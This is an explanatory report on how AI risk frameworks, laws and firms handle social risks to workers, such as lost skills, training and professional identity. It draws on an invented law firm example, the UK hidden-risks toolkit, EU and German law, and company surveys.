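The firm could still include its own future losses in the assessment. In the contracts example, suppose 5% of the tool's raw drafts contain errors and today's seniors catch three-quarters of them, which gives the 1.25% error rate. Now suppose the juniors who wrote only 96 drafts become seniors who catch just a quarter. Six of the tool's 160 monthly drafts would then go out with an error, instead of two. Adding the two errors in contracts that juniors write themselves brings the total from four to eight, and the expected loss rises from £20,000 to £40,000 a month.

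Nobody knows how much drafting experience affects the share of errors that reviewers catch. The firm could begin to find out by planting errors in a few drafts and comparing reviewers with different amounts of drafting experience. Until then, it could enter a range instead of a single figure, so the uncertainty doesn't justify leaving out its future reviewers.

A firm's risk register is less likely to capture a loss to the occupation than a loss to the firm itself. If the firm plans to hire its reviewers from competitors, even a flawless register of its own risks would show almost nothing about a shortage of reviewers across the profession. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 do ask organisations to consider harm to people outside them, so a firm could add harm to the occupation to its register. It still couldn't estimate that harm alone, because whether there is a shortage depends on what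 all the other firms do.

This is a limit in principle on what one organisation's register can show, but not on risk assessment in general. Weidinger and colleagues note that some harms have effects too small to detect in individual interactions but noticeable across a whole system. A regulator or professional body could combine figures on junior practice from many firms.

### Can a firm just add more lines?

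Since most of these gaps are omissions, the natural response is to extend the frameworks. Selbst and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that designers draw the boundary of the system to include at least one social element, such as an institution or a possible human action, alongside the technical ones. They don't want designers to include everyone and everything a system touches, because that would lose the benefits of simplifying.

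Extending a risk framework to cover social risks may have to begin before the risk manager sees the tool. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* examines the tender for a recommendation system in a public employment service and traces how context missing from the requirements led to problems at several levels, from the algorithm to the institution. Similarly, if a law firm specifies only speed and accuracy when it buys a contract tool, a later assessment against those requirements will miss the effects on its junior lawyers.

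Longer registers also have drawbacks. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguishes between *primary* and *secondary* risks. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor gets the blame and loses money or reputation. Power argued that organisations were spending more and more effort on secondary risks and neglecting the primary ones.

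One of Power's examples is the student reference. Universities wrote blander references to protect themselves, employers stopped finding them useful, and some employers hired consultants to check candidates instead. Power said each new rule was reasonable on its own, but together they led people to keep their honest opinions private or bury them in disclaimers. He thought this was "profoundly damaging to professional cultures", because society relies on professionals to make judgements that may later turn out to be wrong.

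The same could happen to a line about junior lawyers' skills. The partner responsible for it might make every junior attend a course on AI and sign a form for each draft she has checked. The forms would protect the firm if a client complained, but the juniors would learn very little from them and have less time to practise. A target of 200 drafts could also make the juniors' work worse, if they rushed through easy contracts to reach it.

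Power's evidence for the trend is thin. He calls his own survey of old accountancy magazines impressionistic, and his lecture includes no measure of how much effort went into secondary risks. The mechanism is still believable, and people who want to add social risks to a register should expect it to have some effect.

His objection has since become the sharper claim that managing everything as a risk ends in managing nothing. Toye Scott and colleagues put it roughly this way when they connect the lecture with *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009), an essay on enterprise risk management and the financial crisis. The essay criticises more than the number of risks organisations listed. It argues that enterprise risk management preserved boundaries and followed "the logic of the audit trail" when it should have confronted how things were connected, and that the security it offered was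 limited at best and illusory at worst. This supports the critics of technical frameworks, who also object that firms assess one tool at a time.

In the lecture, Power called for an "intelligent" risk management that could question the effects of its own controls, and for organisations that experiment instead of merely complying. He did not recommend ignoring risks that are hard to measure. A later paper he wrote with Hardy and others (2020) is milder. As Toye Scott and colleagues summarise it, calculating every risk precisely may be impossible, but it is still worth considering how to contain the problems that arise and learn from them.

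The objection applies most strongly to scoring professional identity, because a precise number for a disputed loss offers the false security that Power describes. It applies much less to recording things that a firm can count. The firm with the ten juniors could add one line for the drafts each of them writes and another for the combined hours that its tools take over from each job. It could leave its lawyers, including the juniors who used to write the contracts, to discuss what those hours were worth.

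## Which assessment methods and laws cover social risks?

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave each organisation to decide how closely to examine the effects on its staff. Other methods start with those effects, and some laws require employers to tell workers about an AI system or protect them from it. These methods and laws differ in who does the assessment and what counts as harm. A junior lawyer at the invented law firm could be a hard case for all of them. Suppose she likes her AI assistant, feels no stress and keeps her job, but gradually stops thinking of herself as someone who writes legal advice. An assessor who looks only for stress, surveillance and job loss will not notice this change.

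### The UK government's toolkit for "hidden" risks

*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), the most detailed of these methods, came out of the UK government's deployment of Assist, a generative AI tool that helps its communications staff brainstorm, draft and review their work. Government Communications, the government's communications service, began piloting Assist in November 2023, and it became the first general-purpose AI tool that the government approved for use across its organisations. The team behind Assist expected side effects but found no practical framework for anticipating them, so it wrote the toolkit and published it in June 2025.

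The team defines a hidden risk as an unintended consequence that people tend to overlook until it becomes an obvious problem. In one scenario, an employer automates all of Marco's easy tasks so that he can spend the whole day on demanding ones. He enjoys this at first. But the routine emails had given him a rest, and without them he and his colleagues become tired, stressed and less productive. Their employer doesn't see the connection and may automate even more.

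Marco and the people in the other scenarios are fictional. The team calls the scenarios thought experiments and explains that AI is too new for there to be many real cases. The scenarios show how a harm could happen, but they aren't evidence that it does. The toolkit's six risk categories have a somewhat firmer basis, because the team looked for potential problems in a random sample of early prompts to Assist, drew on existing lists of AI risks, and consulted people inside and outside government.

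| Category | What can go wrong | Example from the invented law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | People use inaccurate or mediocre outputs. | Juniors don't have time to check a draft properly. |
| Task-tool mismatch | People use the tool for something it does badly. | A lawyer asks the drafting assistant to predict a ruling. |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | The launch affects how people feel or what they think the organisation values. | Juniors conclude that the partners care more about speed than quality. |
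| Workflow and organisational challenges | Using the tool creates extra work or changes how people work. | Lawyers spend the time they saved on checking. |
| Ethics | The tool breaches ethical norms, legal rights or codes of conduct. | The assistant works worse for some groups of staff. |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | The tool replaces people or contact that mattered. | Juniors stop asking their seniors questions. |

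Each category has a set of prompt questions, and several are closely related to professional identity. They include whether staff could see the tool as a threat to their job, the type of work they do or their expertise, and whether it takes over tasks that people enjoy. The team also suggests considering what the launch might signal about how much the organisation values its staff, and whether people could lose skills they still need. Another question is about expertise that matters to the public, with thatching and stonemasonry as examples of skills that declined after the industrial revolution.

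An organisation applies the toolkit in five steps:

1. It sets up a working group with varied skills. The group for Assist included data scientists, behavioural scientists, and specialists in human resources and training.
2. The group uses the prompt questions to list every risk it can think of, however unlikely. The Assist team also surveyed and interviewed users.
3. The group ranks the risks by likelihood and severity. The Assist team started with more than 100 hypothetical risks and kept 33 as priorities.
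4. It decides how to monitor and reduce each priority risk. In the Assist team, each member took charge of one category. They tracked some risks with existing data, such as login rates, and others with new survey questions.
5. It keeps reviewing the risks. The Assist team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to do this.

The group records its work in a risk register, for which Government Communications supplies a spreadsheet with *A human-centred approach to scaling and de-risking AI tools* (2025). The method changes what goes into this familiar format, but a disputed loss is still difficult to score.

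The toolkit tends to treat what staff lose as an obstacle to adoption. Each category includes examples of how the risks could threaten the AI tool's success: staff who fear for their jobs may not use it, and performance may suffer when staff lose tasks they enjoy. One of the Assist team's responses was to emphasise in its communications that the tool would support people's expertise rather than replace it. This may reassure staff, but it doesn't change which tasks they do.

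The team also recommends designing tools for the tasks that staff least want to do. This is in tension with Marco's story, in which the menial tasks turned out to be useful. In a law firm, a dull task may also teach juniors a lot, as document review seems to have done.

Government Communications doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of the toolkit. Its *Accelerating content creation for government communicators* reports that by May 2025 Assist had more than 4,500 users, who saved about three hours a week on average, and that 98% of those surveyed found it useful. A later overview, *Supporting communicators with generative AI*, recommends the toolkit but mentions no test of it. These results don't cover whether users' roles or skills changed, or how many of the 33 risks materialised. A fair test would be to give the toolkit to some teams and an ordinary risk register to similar ones,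 then check a year later which teams had foreseen more of their problems.

The toolkit could detect a change in professional identity, but only if the working group asked the right people. The junior lawyer doesn't feel threatened, so asking about threats would not identify the change in her, though asking about lost skills might. Neither question would show how she now describes her profession. A firm could find that out by asking every junior what a good lawyer does, once before the launch and again each year.

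The UK Government's newer *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) gives these questions much less space and doesn't mention the earlier toolkit. Its nine categories include finance, security and fairness, and its closest question is whether the system could affect someone's physical or mental well-being. Job transformation, morale and the loss of human skills appear only in an appendix of possible impacts. The appendix suggests measuring job transformation by the number of tasks automated within a role, which is easy to count, but the scoring table has no thresholds for it.

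Under the table's thresholds, training costs above £100,000 count as catastrophic. A department that paid for a lot of extra training to preserve its juniors' skills could therefore get a worse score than one that did nothing. In practice, this method would mostly detect stress, absence and resignations.

### How a search tool could cost someone her expert status

The hidden-risks toolkit relies on a working group to imagine how a tool could lead to harm. *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (Gausen, Mitra and Lindley, 2023) offers a more structured way to do this. It covers AI systems that extract knowledge from an organisation's files and present it to staff, such as a chat assistant that can search a law firm's documents. It excludes system failures to focus on the risks of systems that work.

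The Consequences-Mechanisms-Risks Framework has three levels. A *consequence* is a broad change that matters morally. A *mechanism* is the specific process in the system that causes it. A *risk* is a way workers could then lose value, power or wellbeing. The four consequences are commodification (treating pieces of knowledge as interchangeable, whoever produced them), appropriation (taking knowledge for the system's own use, usually without permission), concentration of power, and marginalisation.

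Suppose a senior lawyer has written notes on shipping contracts for ten years, and the assistant shows a colleague a paragraph from them without naming her. In the framework, the mechanism is what Gausen and colleagues call *knowledge extractivism*, and the consequence is appropriation. The colleague has no reason to phone her and may not even know that she is the expert.

She could lose value because she gets less recognition and feels less ownership of her work. She could lose power because the firm can replace her more easily, which weakens her position in pay negotiations. Her wellbeing could suffer because people in her situation may feel "alienated from their work identity and expert status".

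Once the firm knows the mechanism, it can change it, for instance by having the assistant show who wrote each paragraph so that colleagues still know whom to call. Gausen and colleagues recommend keeping this context but note that some authors may not want to be named, so the system also needs consent or privacy controls.

People who design or deploy a system can apply the framework by checking which mechanisms the system contains, working out how each could affect workers, and deciding which to fix first. The suggested procedure does not include workers, which is surprising for a method concerned with their power.

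The framework is based on a literature review. The researchers also tried it out in two workshops with technology researchers and developers from their own company, and made minor changes afterwards. They leave its evaluation to future work, including how common each mechanism is. The framework also leaves out benefits, such as a junior being able to find the shipping notes in seconds.

This method deals with work identity more explicitly than any other here. It also covers the junior lawyer, through a mechanism called *worker dispossession*, in which people lose skills because they get fewer opportunities to practise them. But the framework only predicts such losses, so the firm would still have to talk to both lawyers to find out whether they have happened.

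### An assessment that includes the workers

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation, published the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* in 2023. This guidance explains to employers and engineers how to involve workers and their representatives in designing, developing and deploying an AI system. The UK's data protection regulator supported it through its grants programme.

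The assessment starts from what the system will do and how workers expect it to affect their jobs. The participants compare this with a standard of good work, which IFOW's *AI at work* defines as work that promotes dignity, autonomy and equality, offers fair pay and conditions, and gives people a sense of community and support to develop their talents. The assessment should lead to measures that reduce the risks and increase the benefits, followed by continued monitoring. IFOW's *GWAIA* (2024), a guide for union representatives, adapts the method for the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. Companion guidance explains how to use it in collective bargaining.

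This definition of good work covers much of what the invented firm's register left out. If juniors no longer learn to draft, they aren't getting enough support to develop their talents. If they no longer talk to senior colleagues, the sense of community may suffer. Any participant can also raise professional identity, although it isn't a separate part of the definition.

The assessment's findings therefore depend on who takes part. If juniors and paralegals disagree about who should draft, the assessment can reveal the disagreement before the firm buys the assistant, but it can't resolve it. A junior who is happy with the assistant may see no reason to speak up. The method is also voluntary. British data protection law applies when an AI system processes personal data, but a firm can comply with it without asking how its juniors learn.

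### Treating the change as a health hazard

Occupational health specialists already have a method for finding harm in the way an employer organises work. *ISO 45003*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2021, gives guidelines on *psychosocial hazards*, the ways work is designed, managed or socially organised that can harm workers' health. It isn't specific to AI. It supplements ISO 45001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Auditors can certify an organisation against ISO 45001 but not against ISO 45003, which contains only guidance.

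Managers consult workers and their representatives, and combine what they hear with evidence such as surveys and absence records. They then identify the hazards and choose measures against them, preferably changing the work itself before offering help to individuals.

The hazards in the guidelines include unclear roles, little control over one's work, underused skills, meaningless tasks, a lack of recognition and few opportunities to develop skills. They closely match what happened to the experienced loan consultants at the German bank. Because these hazards are features of the job, the bank could have recorded them before any consultant fell ill.

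ISO 45003 works well for finding the working conditions that often accompany an identity threat, but is much less suited to finding a change in identity that nobody minds and that does no harm to health. An assessor could list the junior lawyer's lack of drafting practice as a hazard, but would probably give it a low priority if she is healthy and content. A shift in how lawyers see their profession would not by itself count as a hazard.

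### What the EU AI Act requires employers to tell workers

The European Union's AI Act applies its main workplace duties only to *high-risk* systems. Under Article 26, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives, before using such a system at work, that the workers will be subject to it. This rule doesn't require the employer to ask for their agreement or assess how the system will affect their profession.

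The high-risk employment uses listed in the Act include recruitment and decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal. They also include monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits.

In December 2026, the duty to inform workers under Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't yet apply. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Article 26. National laws may already require employers to give workers similar information.

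An ordinary writing or coding assistant normally won't be high-risk even after December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, base the classification on the provider's intended use and treat the Act's list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. A company that sells an assistant for drafting letters or writing code doesn't normally intend it for hiring or monitoring people. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, from the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the final guidelines were due by the end of the year.

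Some assistants could still count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the Commission reads the employment category broadly, and the examples in DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* include tools that assess performance or support promotion decisions. If a vendor sold the law firm's assistant with an AI feature that rated lawyers on their drafts, that feature would probably be high-risk. The vendor couldn't avoid this classification by splitting the system into harmless-looking parts, because the draft guidelines treat parts that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Requiring a manager to confirm each rating wouldn't be enough to avoid it either. If the firm itself repurposed a general assistant to rate its staff, it could take on the much heavier duties of a provider.

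Classifying systems by their intended purpose makes sense for tools that managers use on workers, because hiring and monitoring are intended uses. It is a poor way to find social risks, which are mostly side effects. For example, an assistant might change how lawyers understand their profession even though it wasn't sold for that purpose.

The EU AI Act requires every employer that uses AI to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use AI systems on its behalf, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A firm could use the training to discuss which drafts juniors should still write themselves, but it could also comply by teaching them only how the AI assistant works and when to distrust it. The Act therefore does much more to make monitoring and automated personnel decisions visible than to reveal changes in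 professional identity.

### What German works councils can demand

German law gives workers a say over many systems that the AI Act treats as low-risk. Employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them. Since June 2021 the Works Constitution Act has explicitly required employers to inform the council in good time when they plan working methods that involve AI. Employers must also discuss with the council how the plans will affect the nature and demands of employees' work, early enough to take its suggestions into account. When the council has to assess the use of AI, the law treats an expert as necessary, so the council doesn't have to prove that it needs one.

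These rules cover an ordinary writing assistant. A council in the invented firm could ask who will write first drafts after the launch and how junior staff will learn. The employer must discuss these questions but can go ahead with the launch even if the council objects.

On some matters the council has a stronger right, *co-determination*, which means the employer needs the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation committee. This right covers technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. It would usually cover an assistant that logs each person's prompts for the employer. It also covers training if the employer changes people's tasks so much that their existing skills are no longer enough.

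A German works council's say over AI tools can depend on whether the tools let the employer monitor staff. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts under company rules. The co-determination right on monitoring didn't apply because the employer couldn't see what employees typed. The court also held that the rules concerned how people did their work, which the employer could decide alone. The council would have been in a much stronger position if the company had bought an assistant that recorded every prompt, although the effect on people's skills might have been the same.

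The right to discuss the nature of the work is the part of German law most likely to reveal a change in professional identity. But it doesn't require anyone to look for such a change, and a works council represents the whole workforce, not only junior staff. Councils can also use their stronger rights over monitoring and training to bargain for wider agreements, so the law's effect depends partly on what they choose to negotiate.

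### Digital work systems in New South Wales

New South Wales was the first Australian state to address AI specifically in its health and safety law, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*. The law defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", according to the regulator's summary, SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*. An ordinary writing assistant fits this definition, whatever its maker intends it for.

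The Act requires a business to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. If a system allocates work, the business must also consider particular dangers, which LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* lists as excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discriminatory decisions. An assistant that only drafts letters doesn't allocate work, so only the first of these duties would apply.

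The Act also gives people with a safety entry permit, usually union officials, a new power to require a business to help them inspect the relevant system if they suspect a breach of safety law. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A permit holder could find that a scheduling system sets an impossible pace, but would find out much less about whether juniors are learning by inspecting a drafting assistant, because the evidence is in how the firm divides the work.

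The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for preparing guidelines on inspections took effect that day. In April the two main duties still needed a proclamation to bring them into force. SafeWork NSW says this will happen after the guidelines are published, but the law firm Holding Redlich says the duties can take effect before then. The inspection power can't start until at least a month after the first guidelines are published. Employers in the state already have to manage psychosocial hazards under existing safety rules, so workers have some protection during the delay.

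Like ISO 45003, the new duties protect health. They would probably cover a junior lawyer who becomes ill because the assistant leaves her only checking to do, but not one who is content but learning little. They are best suited to finding overwork and surveillance, which the Act names directly.

The rest of Australia may follow New South Wales. FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reports that Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, issued guidance in July 2026 warning that new AI at work can create or change safety risks. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) statement *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) reports that in October a major safety review proposed new protections from AI and psychological harm. If Safe Work Australia develops model laws on substantially the same subject, the New South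 Wales minister must review the Act, so the state could revise its duties soon after they begin.

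## What do firms do about social risks, and does it work?

Few of the methods and laws described so far oblige a firm to protect anyone's role or training, so much depends on what firms choose to do. Suppose the invented law firm requires every junior to write ten contracts a month without the AI assistant. The rule is only a policy until juniors follow it, and even then it may achieve nothing. To find out, the firm would have to test whether its juniors catch more errors than juniors at a similar firm without the rule. The large company surveys mostly record policies, and the company case studies mostly describe practices without measuring their effects.

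### Which AI risks firms act on

Between December 2025 and January 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey asked about 500 organisations which AI risks they considered relevant and which they were actively working to reduce. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI from a Stanford University institute, gives detailed results, including these:

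| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively work to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| Workforce displacement | 16% | 11% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% |

Organisations are more than six times as likely to work on inaccuracy as on workforce displacement, mostly because few consider displacement relevant to them. If every organisation that considers it relevant were working on it, the share doing so would rise only from 11% to 16%. A year earlier, 20% considered it relevant, but in a survey of this size the fall could be due to chance.

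Displacement usually means that people lose their jobs. The survey had no category for people who keep their job but lose tasks, standing or the chance to learn. A firm that kept drafting work for its junior staff could truthfully answer that it was doing nothing about displacement. The figures therefore can't show how many firms deal with social risks in the wider sense. The number is probably small, since job losses are easier to notice than lost chances to practise.

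Some employers may also see a smaller workforce as a goal rather than a risk, since a company that buys AI partly to save labour has little reason to list the saving as a danger. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports another McKinsey survey, of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those whose organisations used AI, 39% expected it to reduce the total number of employees over the next year. The two surveys had different respondents, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. In 2025, 32% expected a reduction, but only 14% reported one a year later.

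Who is in charge of AI may matter too, because a head of security is likely to look for security problems first. In the survey of 500 organisations, primary responsibility for AI governance lay most often with information security (21%), risk and compliance (19%) or a dedicated AI governance role (17%). Human resources wasn't among the listed functions, and only 1% of respondents chose "other", though HR staff may still contribute without having primary responsibility.

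McKinsey also asked what organisations' responsible AI policies had achieved. Thirty-six percent of respondents said the policies had improved business operations and 25% said they had reduced the number of AI incidents, while 20% saw no significant effect. These are opinions, often from people who run the policies themselves. None of the listed effects concerned employees' roles or skills, so the survey could not show whether the policies helped with either.

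### What companies disclose about their workers

Public documents cover more firms, but in less detail. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) reports the first results of the AI Company Data Initiative, which collected public information on 2,972 companies. About 44% said they had an AI strategy, but only 14% showed evidence of a policy to reduce AI's negative effects on workers. Thirty-one percent offered training or reskilling, and 12% offered structured training across the organisation. About 70 companies (2.3%) had a way for employees to complain about AI.

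Companies may do more than they publish, as the Foundation and UNESCO acknowledge. Disclosure also differs by region. Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers* reports that only 7% of the 1,279 Asian companies in the study disclosed any such safeguards. These companies make up 43% of the sample, so if the 7% and the figure for the whole sample count the same safeguards, the share among all other companies is about 19%. This shows that Asian companies publish less about protecting their workers, not that they protect them less.

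The figures can also overstate what companies do, because a published policy may change nothing. A promise to protect employees from AI bias doesn't specify which tools it covers or what the company will do. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO contrast such promises with rules that someone could check, such as a ban on intrusive monitoring or a yearly bias audit of screening software. A rule that junior staff write a minimum number of drafts would be just as easy to check, but their examples concern surveillance and bias.

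Companies that publish figures on their training often report how many people attended. The financial company Prudential, for instance, reports that its "AI for All" programme has educated around 5,000 employees. This shows that the training is taking place, but not whether employees learned anything or whether their jobs improved. Only about 8% of the companies in the study publish any figures on participation in their training or its impact.

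Disclosure standards may be part of the problem. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) writes that AI's growing effect on jobs has outpaced both disclosure frameworks and policy. If a reporting standard doesn't cover how juniors learn, companies have little reason to collect that information, and investors can't compare companies on it.

### What staff name when researchers ask them

The risks that employees name can differ from those in a risk manager's survey. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) studied Argonne National Laboratory, an American research centre with several thousand employees. In January 2024 the laboratory released Argo, an internal chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between April and July, the researchers surveyed 66 employees and interviewed 22 of them. About half worked in science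 and half in operations, which includes finance, human resources and communications. The survey included an open question about ethical concerns, so employees could describe problems in their own words rather than choose from a list.

Like the organisations in McKinsey's survey, many worried about false outputs and data security. They also worried about relying too much on AI, about hiring and jobs at the laboratory, and about the future of academic publishing and citation. Scientists use publications and citations to earn credit for their work and show their ability. A change in the value of publications could therefore alter a scientist's standing even if her job and daily tasks stayed the same.

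The study can't show how common these worries were. Participants volunteered in response to mailing lists and presentations, and few of them had made generative AI a regular part of their work. Much of what they described was expected rather than experienced. The tools they discussed were also far weaker than today's.

Argo recorded who used it, when and how much text they exchanged, but it didn't store their questions or its answers. This protected staff from managers who might read their prompts, but it also meant that the laboratory couldn't use its logs to track which tasks people had handed to AI. An employer with logs like these can ask its staff, as Wagman and colleagues did, or monitor them more closely, which creates a new social risk.

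How much strain an employer finds from AI depends on whom it asks. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 47% of the middle managers and individual contributors who used AI reported at least one strain from it, such as mental fatigue, pressure to take on more work or anxiety about their career. Among executives and senior managers, the share was 31%. Executives and senior managers gave 72% of the answers, so averaging all the answers would give about 35%, much closer to their share than to the other group's.

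### Early optimism in professional firms

A firm may see no need for safeguards if its professionals are happy with the technology. In *Generative AI Beyond the Hype*, Kronblad, Jonsson and Pemer (2024) studied how law, architecture and audit firms reacted to generative AI. The professionals didn't see it as a threat and mostly embraced it, although it had yet to produce results. The main worry the researchers report was a commercial one, that firms might overlook more suitable and more profitable technologies.

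Since then, the technology has moved beyond answering questions, and 40% of respondents from large organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey said they were scaling up AI agents. The division of work has also begun to shift. For example, some junior consultants now manage client projects. Across all industries, 80% of the survey's respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37% credited it with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

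The professionals therefore welcomed a technology that, in 2024, had not yet changed much for them. They may have been right that it was no threat, but librarians were also relaxed about internet search in its early years. A firm that decided in 2024 that it needed no safeguards has good reason to ask its staff again, including anyone who has joined since.

### Letting juniors reassure seniors

Some firms hope that juniors will teach their seniors to use AI. This is cheap, and it could preserve some of the contact between them that AI would otherwise reduce. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues studied this idea in a 2024 working paper, *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*. According to VentureBeat's *Harvard, MIT and Wharton research reveals pitfalls of relying on junior staff*, they interviewed 78 junior consultants in mid-2023. The consultants had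 just used GPT-4 to solve a business problem in an experiment. SHRM's *Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky* identifies their employer as Boston Consulting Group. The researchers asked the consultants how they would deal with managers' concerns about the risks.

The juniors' advice contradicted what generative AI experts recommended at the time. One reason, according to MIT Sloan, was that the juniors didn't understand the technology deeply enough. The Decoder adds that their suggestions weren't necessarily wrong and that they had a basic grasp of the pitfalls. But they wanted to change how users and managers behaved rather than how the system worked, and they relied too heavily on people's judgement.

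In the invented law firm, a junior might advise a partner to read every draft carefully. An expert might first measure how often the assistant invents a citation, then have the firm connect it to a database that rejects nonexistent cases. Warwick Business School lists similar company-wide measures that the researchers favour, including a library of effective prompts, a way to report incidents, and work with developers to specify what a system can and can't do. The researchers also want seniors to get proper training of their own.

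The study compared the juniors' advice with expert opinion but didn't test what happened when managers followed the advice. Junior consultants can't redesign their employer's software, so we would expect them to suggest things they and their managers could do themselves. They were also new to GPT-4, and today's juniors have far more experience with such tools.

The finding doesn't give firms a reason to leave juniors out of decisions about AI either. A junior who can't explain why a model invents citations may still know which parts of her training have disappeared. Training seniors separately could also avoid the kind of tension that arose at Suburban, where technologists had to teach doctors to run the CT scanner.

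### Redesigning jobs

Firms often redesign work around AI, though usually to make more money from it. Tinkoff and colleagues identify 92 "high performers", respondents who say their organisation gets significant value and at least 5% of its operating profit from AI. Nearly three-quarters of them report that their organisation has fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents.

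These figures show that managers report redesign in their organisations, but don't prove that it has an effect. Redesign may raise profits, or firms where AI already works well may have more reason to redesign. The respondents were also judging their organisation's finances, and a redesign could raise profits by removing the tasks that taught juniors the job.

The software company SAP has a policy of using AI for repetitive tasks, data analysis and decision support, and leaving final judgement and complex problem-solving to employees. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO report that SAP also formally introduces every new AI feature, with material on how it affects users' workflows. Someone therefore has to consider how a feature will change people's work before they start using it, which most technical frameworks don't require.

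But the case study relies on SAP's own disclosures and doesn't measure whether jobs improved. The rule is also less protective than it seems. English law firms divided work in a similar way when they gave up document review, and may have lost part of their juniors' training as a result. Experienced staff lose little under such a rule because they already have the judgement needed for the work it reserves for them.

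McKinsey Quarterly advises companies to decide what entry-level jobs are for before deciding how many to offer, and to design these jobs to build expertise, with coaching from managers and learning as part of daily work. This is sensible advice from a consultancy, but it isn't evidence that companies that follow it end up with better-trained staff.

### Protecting practice for juniors

A few of Anthropic's engineers sometimes turn down AI help to keep up their skills, but this depends on each engineer having the willpower and the time. The interim checks at the consulting firm whose juniors took on senior work go further, because they give managers a chance to find gaps in a junior's knowledge. The accounts of the firm don't report any test of whether those gaps are then closed.

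Infosys, an information technology company, has employees practise professional skills in simulators that use generative AI. Because trainees can make mistakes there without harming a client, simulation could solve the problem that routine work no longer pays for training. It could also offer difficult cases that a junior might otherwise meet only once in several years. The case study gives no results, though, so it is unclear whether people who do well in the simulator also do well at work.

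The most relevant evidence is still the study of four investment banks, where juniors who helped interpret the results of analytical software developed more expertise, but they were not randomly assigned to that role. The writing experiment was randomised and found that people who worked on their own ideas with AI kept their confidence, but it did not measure what they could do.

The firm with ten juniors and a contract tool could turn the planted-errors check into an experiment. For a year, five randomly chosen juniors could write ten drafts a month while the other five write four, and the firm could then compare how many errors each group finds. With ten people, the test would detect only a very large difference. To detect smaller differences, several firms would need to pool their results, perhaps through a professional body. That body could also arrange for firms that hope to hire the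 trained juniors later to share the cost.

### Giving staff a say over tools

Employers can let individuals decide whether to use AI, or consult the workforce before introducing it. Individual choice does little for people affected by their colleagues' choices, such as the engineers who had to review code that product managers wrote with AI.

Consultation can cover these effects on colleagues, because engineers can ask for reviewing time before the product managers start. Some evidence also links consultation to better outcomes. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) analysed OECD surveys and found that workers reported better outcomes where employers consulted or trained them. In the same surveys, which a G7 compendium on AI at work cites, about 80% of workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and 8% said it had made it worse.

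This is better evidence of an effect than most of what companies publish, but it is only a correlation. Employers who consult their staff probably treat them well in other ways too, and workers may rate a tool more highly because someone asked their opinion. The surveys covered manufacturing and finance, and predate ChatGPT. They also relied on workers' own reports, which would miss a junior employee who is happy with a tool but learning little from it.

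Employees in the Argonne study were involved in a more modest way. Wagman and colleagues told them that the laboratory would use the research to improve its systems. But Argo was already in place, so staff could influence how it was developed but not whether it was introduced. By then, some people may have become used to a tool that others would have preferred not to have.

### Rules on credit and disclosure

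The 2023 agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios set rules on AI and writers' credit. Text that AI produced didn't count as literary material, so a studio couldn't use it to reduce a writer's credit. A studio had to tell a writer if material it gave her came from AI, and it couldn't require her to use AI. Credit affects both pay and reputation in Hollywood, so the rules protected a writer's standing as well as her income.

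Writers could enforce the agreement, unlike a statement of principle. But it dealt with formal credit on a script, and couldn't determine how much colleagues admire a writer who polished AI-generated dialogue, or whether that writer feels the script is their own.

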